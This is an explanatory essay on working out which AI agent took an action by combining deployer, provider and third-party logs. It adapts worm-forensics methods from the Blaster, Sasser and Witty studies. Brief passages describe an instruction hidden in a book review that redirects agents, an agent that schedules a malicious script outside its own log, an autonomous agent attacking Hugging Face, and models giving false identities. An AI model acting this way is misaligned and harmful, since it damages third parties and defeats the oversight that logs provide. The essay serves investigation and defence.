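# Reconstructing which AI agent took an action from several parties' logs, using methods from worm forensics

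## What it means to ask which agent acted

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, treats this loop as what makes a system an agent. Companies and private users now run agents that send messages, edit files and change websites with little supervision. When one of them does damage, somebody has to work out which one it was, a task called attribution. The evidence is usually split among whoever ran the agent, the company that served its model, and whoever was harmed. Computer forensics investigators faced a simpler version of this problem with worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine.

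In an invented case, an online bookshop loses its whole catalogue one afternoon. The shop's server log has one deletion request, at 14:02:10, with the name of developer A's agent in the field where a visiting program gives its name. A searches its own log for that afternoon and finds no deletion. Developer B, whom nobody suspected, finds that one of its agents sent a command to delete a product list at 14:03:40. The address in B's log entry belongs to a hosting company that serves hundreds of shops, including this one.

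Several explanations are possible. B's agent may have sent the request under A's name, or A's log may be missing an entry. B's agent may also have damaged a different shop, which would mean there is a second victim who hasn't noticed yet.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent while OpenAI was separately investigating odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to OpenAI. The agent's origin became clear only when the two investigations converged.

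### The parties and their records

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | One running copy of an AI agent, with its own task, context and tools; many instances can share one model | Whichever copy sent the 14:02:10 request |
| Deployer | The person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls its instructions, tools and machines | A for A's agents, B for B's |
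| Provider | The organisation that serves the model and logs the agent's calls to it against an account | A company, P, that rents the same model to A and B |
| Third party | Anyone else whose systems the agent touched, including the victim | The bookshop and its hosting company |
| Developer | A company that builds models or agents, and may also be deployer or provider | A and B, who both run what they build |
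| Tool call | A request by the agent to run a command, fetch a page or use another service, together with the result | The deletion command and the server's reply |
| Transcript | The stored sequence of an instance's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs | The file B opens to see what its agent was doing |

Chocron and colleagues call the provider the "vendor" and the deployer the "operator". The basic difficulty they describe is the same whichever terms are used. The provider sees model calls and accounts but not what the agent does in the outside world, which is all the victim sees.

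The word "instance" comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which compares an instance to an individual aircraft with its own tail number and history of incidents. It is less clear what counts as a single agent. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) analyzed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found that its main agent can start short-lived subagents for parts of a job. They don't count these as independent agents, but each subagent has its own task and session file, so it is an instance by the definition in the table. The subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user", so an investigator who read only that file could mistake them for a human's.

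### Four answers to "which agent?"

The answer to "which agent deleted the catalogue?" could be an instance, a model, an account, or the person or organisation responsible. These are easy to confuse. Chocron and colleagues define attribution in one place as finding the account behind the model calls and in another as finding the operator who deployed the agent, but the account may not belong to that operator.

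Suppose that the bookshop's entry and B's entry do describe the same request.

The model might be the easiest thing to identify, given the right preparation. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to attract attacking agents. One kind of decoy requires a written change record before it releases credentials. Models word these records differently, so a classifier can compare the wording with samples from known models. Where the service also asks the agent to name its model, the researchers use the declaration if it is valid and the wording otherwise. They identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When they told six models to give a false name, the declarations became unreliable, but the wording still helped.

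That is good evidence of which model was used, but not of who was running it. A and B rent the same model from P, so even a perfect identification would leave both under suspicion. Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness, the software wrapped around the model, correctly in 92% of runs with four candidates. This would help more if A and B each wrote their own harness. But the bookshop set no trap. It has only a name in a text field and one deletion request, which contains no prose to classify. *IDs for AI Systems* points out that any attacker can copy a name.

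Suppose P searches its records and finds the deletion command among the outputs it sent to B's account. This identifies the account but not the instance, because B had forty instances running on that account for a dozen customers. Network addresses may not identify the instance either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists them as a possible aid to investigators but expresses doubt that they reliably distinguish one instance from another. If B had run the model on its own machines, there would be no provider's account to find, which is why Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method.

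B might instead find the instance at once, because its transcripts show that run 27 sent the command. But B can't tell whose job run 27 was doing if its agents all share one login and nobody recorded which customer had set which task. Reid and colleagues call this a failure of principal attribution, where the principal is whoever authorised the agent to act. They distinguish it from causal attribution, which means identifying the agent that brought the outcome about. They consider this failure simply a gap in controls that mature technology can already close. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is more cautious and describes identity schemes for agents as still at an early stage. The two judgements are compatible, since Reid and colleagues are describing a single organisation that governs all its own agents, whereas the bookshop has to deal with strangers.

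Tracing an action to a named principal may not identify who was responsible for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) requires two links that an outsider can verify separately, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to its principal, but acknowledges that the principal may be a straw man, a real legal person who is not actually responsible. Conversely, B could accept liability to the bookshop for everything its forty instances did without learning which of them took the action. That would be enough for the shop to get its money, but B still wouldn't know which instance to fix.

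### What happened, what caused it, who answers for it

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of agents, says current practice conflates three questions: what occurred (reconstruction), what caused it (causal attribution), and who is answerable for it (accountability). The distinction applies to all four answers.

For the bookshop, reconstruction might show that run 27 sent a deletion request and the server carried it out, but not why the run sent it. Perhaps a stranger had hidden an instruction in a book review on the site, and any agent that read the review would have done the same. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) places the harm in the whole sequence rather than its last step: what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which human it consulted, and where the command ran. An investigator who has only the last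 step has very little evidence of the cause.

An agent's stored reasoning is of limited use for finding the cause of an action. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the provider returns, which for some leading models is a summary. Sardianos and colleagues do not accept an agent's explanation of itself as evidence of a cause. That seems right as a rule for proof, but the reasoning is still worth reading for leads, and Gruber and Hilgert thought the summaries from one model were informative.

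Deciding who is accountable then requires facts that no log of the deletion contains, such as whether B let its agents delete things without approval and whether the customer asked for the deletion. Gruber and Hilgert call this stage interpretation, which means reasoning about the traces already collected rather than finding new ones. They sort an agent's actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous order, those it started on its own, and those nobody can classify.

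Sardianos and colleagues specify the evidence needed to answer each question. Describing what was recorded requires a sealed record, with proof that nothing in it has changed or gone missing. A claim about causes also requires replays of the episode without the suspect action. Naming a responsible party requires all of this, plus corroboration from independent recorders in separate organisations. Anything less than a sealed record supports only hypotheses, which is all the bookshop, A and B have on Tuesday evening. The scale is perhaps too strict for a shop that just wants compensation, and it belongs to an architecture that nobody has yet built. But the reason for it is hard to dismiss, because in most disputes of this kind the suspects wrote the record. More detailed logs don't solve that problem, and *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that finer-grained results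 do not automatically support stronger claims.

### What a log can prove

A log is a file in which a system adds an entry each time a certain kind of event happens. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a 2006 manual from the US standards institute, mentions that these entries can supply an event's time and origin. An agent's log can hold more. In OpenClaw's transcripts, for example, the entry for a tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier, and a later entry with the same identifier contains the result.

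The time in a log entry may be when the event happened or when the record reached a central collector. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, reports that most systems leave such assumptions unstated. The clock may also be wrong. The review cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Clocks may have improved since, but an investigator can't assume that a particular bookshop's clock has.

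Under their rule for comparing two clocks, if one is off by at most *δ*₁ and the other by at most *δ*₂, the order of two events is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than *δ*₁ + *δ*₂. The bookshop's entry and B's are 90 seconds apart. If both clocks are accurate to within ten seconds, the sum is 20 and the order is certain. The catalogue was gone before B's agent sent its command, so B was not responsible. If each clock could be off by a minute, the sum is 120 and the order is uncertain. This assumes that both entries record the event itself and that nobody forged them. Heinzl and Nissl warn that a forged series of timestamps can be perfectly consistent with itself.

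A cryptographic hash addresses a different problem, that somebody may have changed the file. It is a short string of characters that a fixed procedure computes from the file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different string. An investigator checks a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) lists ways to defeat this check. Somebody can alter the evidence before anyone hashes it. Somebody can also alter it later and replace the old hash with a new one, so the hash should be kept where the people handling the evidence can't reach it. With the older procedures MD5 and SHA-1, a forger can prepare two versions of a file that have the same hash.

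If A hashes its log on Thursday and the hash still matches on Friday, nobody changed the log in between. The match doesn't show whether anyone changed it between Tuesday and Thursday. It also doesn't establish A's defence, which relies on the log containing no record of a deletion. That defence requires completeness, meaning that no entry that should be there is missing, while a matching hash shows only integrity, meaning that the entries present are unchanged. Gaps are common, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing and detached logs as a structural feature of real deployments rather than an edge case.

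This is also why investigators record who has handled the evidence. NIST's manual calls for a log of every person who had custody, what they did and when, with secure storage and all analysis done on copies. This chain of custody is meant to prevent accusations of tampering. A and B would both face such accusations, since each holds the file that could clear it.

Even well-handled, honestly kept logs can conflict. The closest published match to the bookshop's problem is a thought experiment in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026). In it, a customer's system attests that it blocked an agent's action, but the service provider has a record of the action's effect. Both records may be unaltered and come from their stated sources. Li and Xia distinguish those two properties from whether the event took place and what follows legally, and conclude that neither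 side's log settles the matter alone.

### The worm method and AI agents

A Malaysian group, Siti Rahayu, Robiah and colleagues, combined traces of the Blaster and Sasser worms from the logs of attackers' and victims' machines to reveal the true attacker or victim. They did this in two 2010 papers, *Scenario Based Worm Trace Pattern Identification Technique* and *Advanced Trace Pattern For Computer Intrusion Discovery*.

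No published work seems to apply that method to AI agents; searches in December 2026 found none. In related work, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, link separate agent sessions that belong to one attack campaign, scoring 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they don't try to identify the attacker. Applying the worm method to agents is therefore an analogy that has to be tested. One weak point is that an agent given identical inputs need not leave identical traces, as Gruber and Hilgert stress. Copies of a worm run the same code and can be expected to leave much the same traces, so an investigator knows what to look for.

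## How the worm studies read attacker and victim logs together

Sasser first appeared on 30 April 2004 and spread between Windows computers without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It exploited a flaw in LSASS, the part of Windows that checks who is logging in. Every infected machine attacked in the same way, using the same few ports. A port is a number that identifies which program on the receiving computer a connection is for.

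Siti Rahayu and colleagues describe how the Sasser worm spreads. The attacking machine contacts port 445 on its target and sends data that makes LSASS run the attacker's code. That code opens a command shell on the target's port 9996. The attacker connects to the shell and sends commands that make the target fetch a copy of the worm. The target then connects to port 5554 on the attacker, where Sasser runs a small FTP (file-transfer) server, and downloads the copy. When the copy runs, the target starts attacking other machines, half the time at random addresses and otherwise at addresses near its own. The worm's faulty code sometimes crashes LSASS, which makes Windows restart.

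So the attacker opens the connections on 445 and 9996, but the victim opens the one on 5554.

### One connection, two firewall logs

For their 2010 study, Siti Rahayu and colleagues released the Sasser worm on a laboratory network whose machines had people's names. They collected the firewall log and the Windows security, system and application logs from the machines involved. They also captured the raw network traffic and collected the alert log from an intrusion detector, which watches traffic for known signs of attack.

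All three staged attacks started from a machine called Selamat. In Scenario A, Selamat infected Roslan, which then attacked Mohd. Selamat also opened a shell on Yusof but failed to deliver the worm. In Scenario B, the worm passed from Selamat to Ramly, then to Roslan, then to Sahib. In Scenario C, Selamat infected Sahib but failed to deliver the worm to Tarmizi, which Sahib then infected.

The firewall labels a connection OPEN if its own machine started it and OPEN-INBOUND if another machine did, so the same connection has different labels in the attacker's and victim's logs.

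| Port | Purpose | Victim's firewall log | Attacker's firewall log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 445 | Exploit the flaw in LSASS | OPEN-INBOUND | OPEN |
| 9996 | Send commands to the new shell | OPEN-INBOUND | OPEN |
| 5554 | Ask for the worm's file | OPEN | OPEN-INBOUND |

The researchers also found connections on a port in the 3000s, but they don't give its exact number. The worm's file arrived only when there was such a connection. The attacker opened these connections, which fits the older form of FTP, where the server makes a separate connection to send the data.

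The attacker's and victim's logs list the same source and destination for each connection, because the source is whichever machine opened it. That machine is the attacker on ports 445 and 9996, but the victim on port 5554.

A victim's log alone can show the address of the machine that attacked it, but not whether that machine was the origin or an earlier victim. The investigator needs the attacking machine's log to determine that. The matching entry in that log also supports the victim's record of the connection. In the bookshop case, the entry matching the shop's 14:02:10 entry would be an outgoing request in somebody else's log.

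The other logs show what happened inside each machine:

| Log | Victim | Starting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Event 592 (new process): ftp.exe, then a file whose name ends in _up.exe | Event 592: sasser.exe |
| Application | Event 1015: lsass.exe failed (Scenario C only) | The same event, in all three scenarios |
| System | Event 1074: shutdown and restart (Scenario C only) | The same event, in all three scenarios |
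| Intrusion detector | Attempt to exploit LSASS, from the attacker's address to the victim's port 445 | Scanning, from the attacker's address |

The security log is perhaps the most informative of these. On a victim, it records ftp.exe starting, because the worm arrived through that program. One of the researchers launched the worm directly on Selamat, so the log there shows the worm starting without ftp.exe before it.

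### A victim that became an attacker

Scenario B shows how the method works on a chain. The paper lists the traces by role rather than by machine, but it's easy to work out what each machine's log should contain.

An investigator could begin with Sahib, the last machine in the chain. Its firewall log records connections from Roslan on ports 445 and 9996, and one that Sahib opened to Roslan on port 5554. These connections show that Sahib was a victim of Roslan. Roslan's firewall log records the same three connections with the inbound and outbound labels reversed, which confirms that Roslan was the attacker.

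But Roslan's log also contains a victim's entries, with Ramly as the attacker, and its security log shows ftp.exe fetching the worm. Roslan had to receive the worm before passing it on, so it was a victim first and an attacker afterwards. Siti Rahayu and colleagues call such a machine "multi-step". Ramly is also multi-step, and its attacker was Selamat. Selamat's log has only an attacker's entries, so the logs don't trace the worm back any further.

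The paper's tables contain no timestamps, so the order in this reconstruction comes from knowing how Sasser works. An investigator would want to check that order against the recorded times, which is easier for one machine than for two because the entries on Roslan all come from the same clock.

The paper's account of this scenario first states that Selamat infected Ramly completely, then that Selamat was unable to transfer the worm to Ramly. The second "Ramly" is probably a mistake for Roslan, which a summary table lists among Selamat's targets. If so, Roslan's firewall recorded incoming connections on ports 445 and 9996 from both Selamat and Ramly, and only the connection on port 5554 shows which of them delivered the worm. An investigator who checked only port 445 might conclude that Selamat had infected Roslan directly.

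### The Blaster studies

The same group had already studied Blaster, a 2003 worm that spread in much the same way. Blaster exploited a different Windows service through port 135, opened a shell on port 4444, and made the victim download the worm over TFTP, a simpler protocol than FTP, on port 69.

Siti Rahayu, Robiah and colleagues (2009), in *Tracing Technique for Blaster Attack*, set the machines' clocks from a shared time server, then ran Blaster for 30 minutes with one attacker. The paper prints log lines from both sides. The victim's firewall log records a connection at 14:13:34 from the attacker's port 3284 to the victim's port 135. The attacker's firewall log records one at 14:13:33 with the same addresses and ports. A computer normally picks a new source port for each connection, so port 3284 distinguishes this one from others between the same machines, and the two lines almost certainly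 describe the same event.

The researchers turned this into a search procedure. It takes the attacker's address, the source port and the time from the victim's firewall log and looks for a matching line in the attacker's. It then checks whether the intrusion detector raised an alert about the same address.

The next pair of lines fits less well. The attacker's firewall log records an OPEN connection to the victim's port 4444 at 14:13:56. The victim's firewall log records a connection from the same source port, 3297, at 14:14:01, but labels it DROP, meaning the firewall refused it. The paper treats this line as a sign that the attack succeeded, although its own procedure looks for OPEN at this step and would have skipped the line.

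Perhaps the attacker's firewall writes OPEN as soon as its machine tries to connect. Either way, two logs that nobody had tampered with conflict about whether a connection took place. The victim's other logs show that a Windows service crashed and the machine restarted, so the attack had some effect, but the printed lines don't show that a copy of the worm arrived.

The intrusion detector reported scanning from the attacker's address at 14:10:56 and 14:11:43, but the attacker's security log shows Blaster starting at 14:13:08, more than a minute after the second alert. The paper doesn't mention this gap. The detector's clock may have been slow despite the time server, or something else on the attacker's machine may have set off the alerts.

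In *Scenario Based Worm Trace Pattern Identification Technique*, Siti Rahayu and colleagues let Blaster run for an hour on a network of eight machines. The starting machine, Tarmizi, infected all the others except Yusof and Selamat. One of its victims, Sahib, then attacked Yusof. Sahib's firewall log therefore contains both the victim and attacker halves of the pattern, as Roslan's does in the Sasser study.

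This paper also gives the user account that ran each process. On Tarmizi, a user called Kamal started the worm from a file on the desktop. On Sahib, the Windows System account ran the TFTP program and then the worm. Checking the account is a good way to distinguish a machine where a person started the worm from one where it arrived over the network.

Robiah, Siti Rahayu and colleagues (2010), in *New Multi-step Worm Attack Model*, report that two more of Tarmizi's victims, Roslan and Mohd, went on to attack other machines. They reduce the pattern to three stages: scanning, exploiting and leaving effects in the logs. Both papers probably describe the same experiment, because the starting machine, the addresses, the length of the run and the two machines that escaped Tarmizi's attack are the same.

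### How much the experiments prove

These studies show that the mirrored entries exist and that someone who already knows where an attack began can follow them back to its origin. They don't show how often the method would identify the right origin in a real investigation. The researchers chose the attacker before each run, derived the patterns from the same logs they used to illustrate them, and never tried the patterns on an attack whose origin they didn't know. The studies give no error rate for any of the patterns.

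In the Sasser study, victims' logs contained crash traces only in Scenario C. Siti Rahayu and colleagues still include these traces in the general pattern for a victim because crashes are a known side effect of the worm. An investigator who required the full pattern would have missed the victims in the other two scenarios. The paper has no rule for how many of the pattern's traces are enough to identify a victim.

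It also doesn't explain why the starting machine crashed every time. Infected machines often attack their neighbours, so one of them may have attacked Selamat back. Selamat's firewall log should then also contain incoming connections on port 445, but the paper lists none.

Some of the mistakes are in the wording. Section 5.1 of the Sasser paper says that the source address in an intrusion alert identifies the victim and the destination address identifies the attacker. Its tables correctly show the reverse, since the attacker opens the connection on port 445. Siti Rahayu and colleagues make a similar swap near the end of their Blaster paper, where they call the remote machine the victim and the local machine the attacker. An investigator who relied on either description would mistake the victim for the attacker.

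Connections were also much harder to interpret on the internet of May 2004 than in the laboratory. Another worm, Dabber, spread by attacking the FTP server that Sasser installed. According to the antivirus company F-Secure, Dabber scanned random machines for an open port 5554. An incoming connection on that port might therefore have come from Dabber rather than from one of the machine's own victims. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, also had reports of people attacking the same server by hand.

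The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Updated*, a notice from the same month, describes an attack on port 445 that was similar to Sasser and "may mislead folks". That attack lacked Sasser's traffic on ports 5554 and 9996. Port 445 alone would have matched both attacks, which is a reason to use the whole sequence of connections. The similarity also shows how much the researchers left out by testing one worm on a network with no other attackers.

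The largest assumption is that the logs have not been altered. Blaster and Sasser didn't edit the records of what they had done, and the researchers had no reason to, so these experiments don't test what happens when an attacker can alter the logs.

### Tracing a worm across the internet

The laboratory method needs logs from both ends of every infection, which nobody can collect for thousands of machines belonging to strangers. In *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005) traced a worm without logs from any attacker or victim.

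The Witty worm infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes in March 2004. The data used to study it came from two network telescopes, which record traffic sent to large blocks of mostly unused addresses. Each covered 1/256 of all internet addresses. Witty picked its targets at random, so the telescopes received a small sample of what each infected machine sent.

The researchers could work out the rest because Witty's random numbers were predictable. Each number came from the one before it by a fixed formula:

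*X*ᵢ₊₁ = (214,013 × *X*ᵢ + 2,531,011) mod 2³²

Witty made a target address by joining the first 16 bits of one number to the first 16 bits of the next, and took the target port from the first 16 bits of the number after that. A single recorded packet therefore gives half the bits of three consecutive numbers. The researchers tried all 65,536 possibilities for the missing half of the first number and always found exactly one that was consistent with the other two numbers. Once they had a complete number, they could run the formula forwards or backwards.

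After every 20,000 packets, the worm tried to open a disk. If it succeeded, it restarted its generator from the number of milliseconds since the machine was last switched on. That number rises at the same rate as real time, so one machine's starting values should lie on a straight line when plotted against the clock. Kumar and colleagues used this to pick the true values out of thousands of candidates. They could then list every packet the machine had sent, including those the telescopes never received.

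This list serves as the attacker's log. When a new victim first appeared at a telescope, the researchers searched the lists for a packet sent to its address in the previous ten seconds. They estimated that the chance of two infected machines trying the same address within ten seconds was about 1%, so a match was good evidence of who had infected whom. The technique requires every copy of the program to behave exactly predictably.

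One machine didn't follow the formula. It sent packets, all the same size, only to addresses whose second half repeated the first. It appeared near the start of the outbreak but not before. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was running a separate program for launching the worm, and that it was very probably "Patient Zero", the machine from which the attacker released Witty. They gave law enforcement its address, which belonged to a European internet provider.

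That result depended on a mistake by the attacker, who left the launching program running. Kumar and colleagues point out that an attacker can also hide by working through a chain of hijacked computers, in which case Patient Zero would belong to another victim.

The researchers had weaker evidence about the machine's user than about the machine itself. Of 135 infected machines at a US military installation, 110 appeared within ten seconds of the worm's release, far too fast for random scanning. The researchers inferred that the attacker had a list of targets, and therefore knew that the installation used vulnerable products from the security company ISS. They speculated from this, and from how quickly the attacker had written the worm, that he or she was an ISS "insider".

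McLellan (2005), in *analysis of the Witty worm*, called the allegation gratuitous but praised the rest of the paper. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes the list itself, arguing that the military machines were monitoring a large range of addresses and were infected almost at once because they read traffic meant for other computers. Kumar and colleagues had already rejected this explanation because many of the machines began attacking before any infected packet had reached their part of the network.

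Errata Security proposes a different test of who infected whom. Witty's packets varied in length, and the longer ones ended in leftover bytes from the sending machine's memory. A victim's own packets should therefore contain some of its attacker's leftover bytes. Whichever side is right about the list, knowing which products a site uses is poor evidence that somebody works for the company that makes them.

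Network operators could also pool their records to find where a worm started. *Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks* (Xie, Sekar and colleagues, 2005) proposed an algorithm that uses records of which machine contacted which, and when. It picks a connection at random and finds the machine that opened it. It then picks one of the connections that reached that machine shortly before, and keeps stepping backwards until it runs out of connections or reaches a set limit. A worm spreads like a tree, with each infection leading to several more, so walks that start on different branches tend to meet near the root. After many walks, the connections crossed most often are likely to have carried the earliest infections.

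Investigators can run the algorithm without knowing which ports the worm uses or what its code looks like, but they need everybody's records in one place, and competing internet providers are unlikely to agree to that. *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, published a year later by Xie, Sekar and colleagues, divides the work between the networks. Each network runs the walks on its own records. When a walk reaches a connection that came in from another network, that other network receives the record of the connection and continues the walk from there. It learns nothing new from the record, because it logged the same connection on the way out. The mirrored entry therefore lets organisations cooperate without showing each other their internal traffic.

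They tested this in a simulation with ten million machines in more than 16,000 networks. Only 40% of the networks could identify any of the connections that had spread the worm when working alone, but more than 80% could when they cooperated. When every network took part, about 80% of the 100 most suspicious connections were real infections, but this fell to between 30% and 40% when the largest networks refused.

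Unlike the laboratory studies, this work measures how often the method is right, though on simulated worms. Xie and colleagues warn that a participant could withhold records or forge results to implicate an innocent network. They suggest making every participant commit to its results before seeing anyone else's, but they have no complete solution.

### How investigators identified Sasser's author

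The person who wrote Sasser was caught through a reward, not through any of these techniques. Microsoft's analysts spent days searching the worm's code for clues to its author, according to *Microsofts Swift Response Nabbed Sasser Suspect* (Fisher, 2004), but the name came from people who knew the author. They contacted Microsoft in Germany and asked whether they could be paid for information. Microsoft (2004) told them it would consider a reward of up to $250,000 if their information led to a conviction.

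The technical work came afterwards, as a check on what the informants had said. They supplied part of the worm's source code, which infected machines don't receive. CRN's *Teen Confesses To Creating 'Sasser' Worm* quotes a Microsoft official who took this as strong evidence that the informants had got it from the author. Within about a week of the worm's first appearance, German police had searched the home of an 18-year-old student, found the source code on his computer, and obtained a confession. In July 2005 a German court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, and two informants shared the reward, as Microsoft (2005) announced.

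The code contained one useful clue. According to Tech Monitor, its author claimed in hidden comments to have also written NetSky, a family of email worms. The claim was true and would have helped an investigator connect the two cases, but anybody can write such a comment, and it didn't include a name.

If investigators had instead collected every firewall log and traced Sasser back to the first infected machine, they would still have had to find out who was using it. That person might not have been the worm's author, who wasn't the only one to release it. The German broadcaster DW reported that another person had confessed to getting a copy of the code from the author and distributing it. A flawless trace could have ended at that person's computer, without the author's machine appearing in any of the logs.

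## What deployers, providers and third parties each record

Deployers, providers and third parties keep different kinds of log. In the Sasser experiment, every machine kept the same kinds, so each entry in the attacker's firewall log had an obvious counterpart in the victim's. The deployer's log corresponds roughly to the attacker's, and the third party's to the victim's. The provider's log has no equivalent in the worm studies, because a worm carries all its instructions with it, while many agents call a provider's model at every step to choose their next action.

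### The deployer's log

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual Linux machine, gave it a series of tasks, and copied the disk after each one. They compared each copy with the one before to see which files the task had created or changed. Nearly all of OpenClaw's files are in a hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Files | Contents | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls and results, and any reasoning the provider returned | The main record of what the agent did |
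| Settings, with older backups | Model, messaging channels, permissions | What the agent was able to do at the time |
| Persona and memory files | Standing instructions, facts about the user, daily notes | What the agent knew beforehand |
| Scheduled jobs and their history | Each job's timing, task and outcomes | Actions that no user message preceded |
| Subagent registry | Which subagent had which task, and when | Connects a subagent's work to the main agent |
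| Runtime logs, in a separate temporary folder | Start and end of each tool call, connection problems | A check on the transcripts |

The runtime logs record tool calls separately from the transcripts, so if a call is in the runtime log but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up, so restarting the agent two days after an incident can make this check impossible. The transcripts last longer because OpenClaw only renames the file when a user deletes a session.

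Settings and memory may have changed since the incident. An investigator can get the earlier settings from the last backup made before the incident, and can sometimes recover earlier versions of a memory file from the transcript. The transcript contains whatever the agent read from the file or wrote to it, but not changes the user made by hand.

The transcript also misses anything that happens outside the agent's own software. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a malicious script and then exits. An hour later the operating system runs the script, which connects to the attacker's machine. The agent's log contains the scheduling but not the connection. A log of system activity can contain both, but it doesn't contain the conversation with the model, so it can't link the script to a particular request.

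Bao and colleagues' own tool numbers each exchange with the model and attaches that number to the files the agent then writes and to any program that later opens them. In a staged version of this attack, the tool linked the connection to the exchange that had produced the script. It slowed the agent by at most 8% on three other tasks. They haven't yet measured how often the numbers spread too far or get lost.

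Deployers also choose how much to record. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send a running log to a server that the deployer controls. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the deployer has to switch this log on, and separately switch on the recording of prompt text and tool call details. With those details off, the log could contain an entry for a shell command without the command itself.

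OpenClaw's software writes the transcripts, but the deployer controls the machine and can change any file on it. The agent probably can too, because it can run shell commands that can presumably reach the transcript folder unless the deployer has set up the optional sandbox. Some changes are routine, such as when the agent updates its own memory files or deletes one of its setup files after first use.

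### Tracing an action back to a request

Suppose run 27, which the bookshop suspects, was an OpenClaw session. Gruber and Hilgert would start from the tool call that sent the deletion and work backwards through the transcript to find what prompted it. That could be a user's message, a note in memory, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning.

If the message came through Telegram, the transcript contains the sender's name and account number. If run 27 was a subagent, the session index may name the main agent that started it, and the investigator can then search that agent's transcript. If there is no message, the investigator should check the history of scheduled jobs.

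Gruber and Hilgert found that this chain is often recoverable. But in *FALC*, a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) rate existing techniques as good enough to establish what an AI system did, but not to link its actions to a user's input.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. A transcript records the order of events. If a customer wrote "delete the old catalogue" and run 27 deleted a catalogue a few seconds later, that order is convincing evidence that the message caused the deletion. It is much less convincing if run 27 had by then worked for three hours and read forty web pages.

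OpenClaw also doesn't save the full text it sends to the model. It assembles this text from the conversation, the memory files and its standing instructions, some of which may have changed by the time an investigator arrives. In a long session, it replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, though the transcript marks where this happened.

Even the full text wouldn't settle why the agent acted, because the model is nondeterministic. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run, although they fixed every setting they could control. When asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or add a line to a list of tasks it checks periodically. The model's random sampling, small differences in the assembled text, and outside services that return different answers each time all contribute to the variation.

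An investigator who looked only for a scheduled job could therefore wrongly conclude that the user never asked for a reminder. The variation is mostly in what the model writes and which tools it picks. The files that ordinary code produces, such as settings and folder layouts, were the same each time, and OpenClaw records tool calls in a fixed format. A trace pattern for agents should therefore describe one action rather than one request, since the same request can lead to different actions.

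The study covers one agent on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert also left out network traffic, so they don't describe the deployer's equivalent of the firewall entries that the Sasser method relies on.

### The provider's log

Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider keeps the input, output, time, session identifier and account for each call to the model. The records Anthropic offers business customers come close to this. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* lists prompts, responses and tool calls, with a verified user, an organisation, session and message identifiers, and times. A separate account activity log can include the user's network address, as the sample entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* shows.

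For agents that run on a user's own machine, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcript covers Claude's instructions and replies, "not what occurred on the device". The provider learns about an outside action only when the agent's software reports it. If B's agent sent the deletion command and never called the model again, the provider would have a record of the command but not of its result.

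This affects the times as well. In Anthropic's sample transcript, a tool call to read a file has the timestamp 14:02:11, and both the result and the model's next reply have 14:02:38. These appear to be the times of calls to the model, so the agent could have read the file at any point in those 27 seconds.

Anthropic writes these records on its own servers, and customers can only read them. That protects the entries from later changes by the deployer or the agent. But the deployer's software passes the tool results to the model and could alter them first, and the provider would then store a false result.

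The transcripts also omit images, the model's reasoning, and the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. OpenClaw puts its persona and memory files in the system prompt, so a provider's record without it wouldn't supply the text that OpenClaw fails to save. Anthropic may hold more than it lets customers retrieve.

A missing session is hard to interpret. Anthropic's system returns the same "not found" error whether the session never existed, has expired, belongs to an organisation that the investigator can't access, or is covered by an agreement that Anthropic won't retain its data. Sessions that reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service are also missing.

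Other providers have similar gaps. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a monitoring system for these customers that keeps the content on machines they control and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert.

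If B had an agreement like that, B would hold the only copy of run 27's conversation. Staeves and colleagues point out that usage and billing records may be the only evidence when investigators can't reach the model. Those records might show that B's account was busy at 14:03, but that would help very little because forty instances were using it.

### The third party's log

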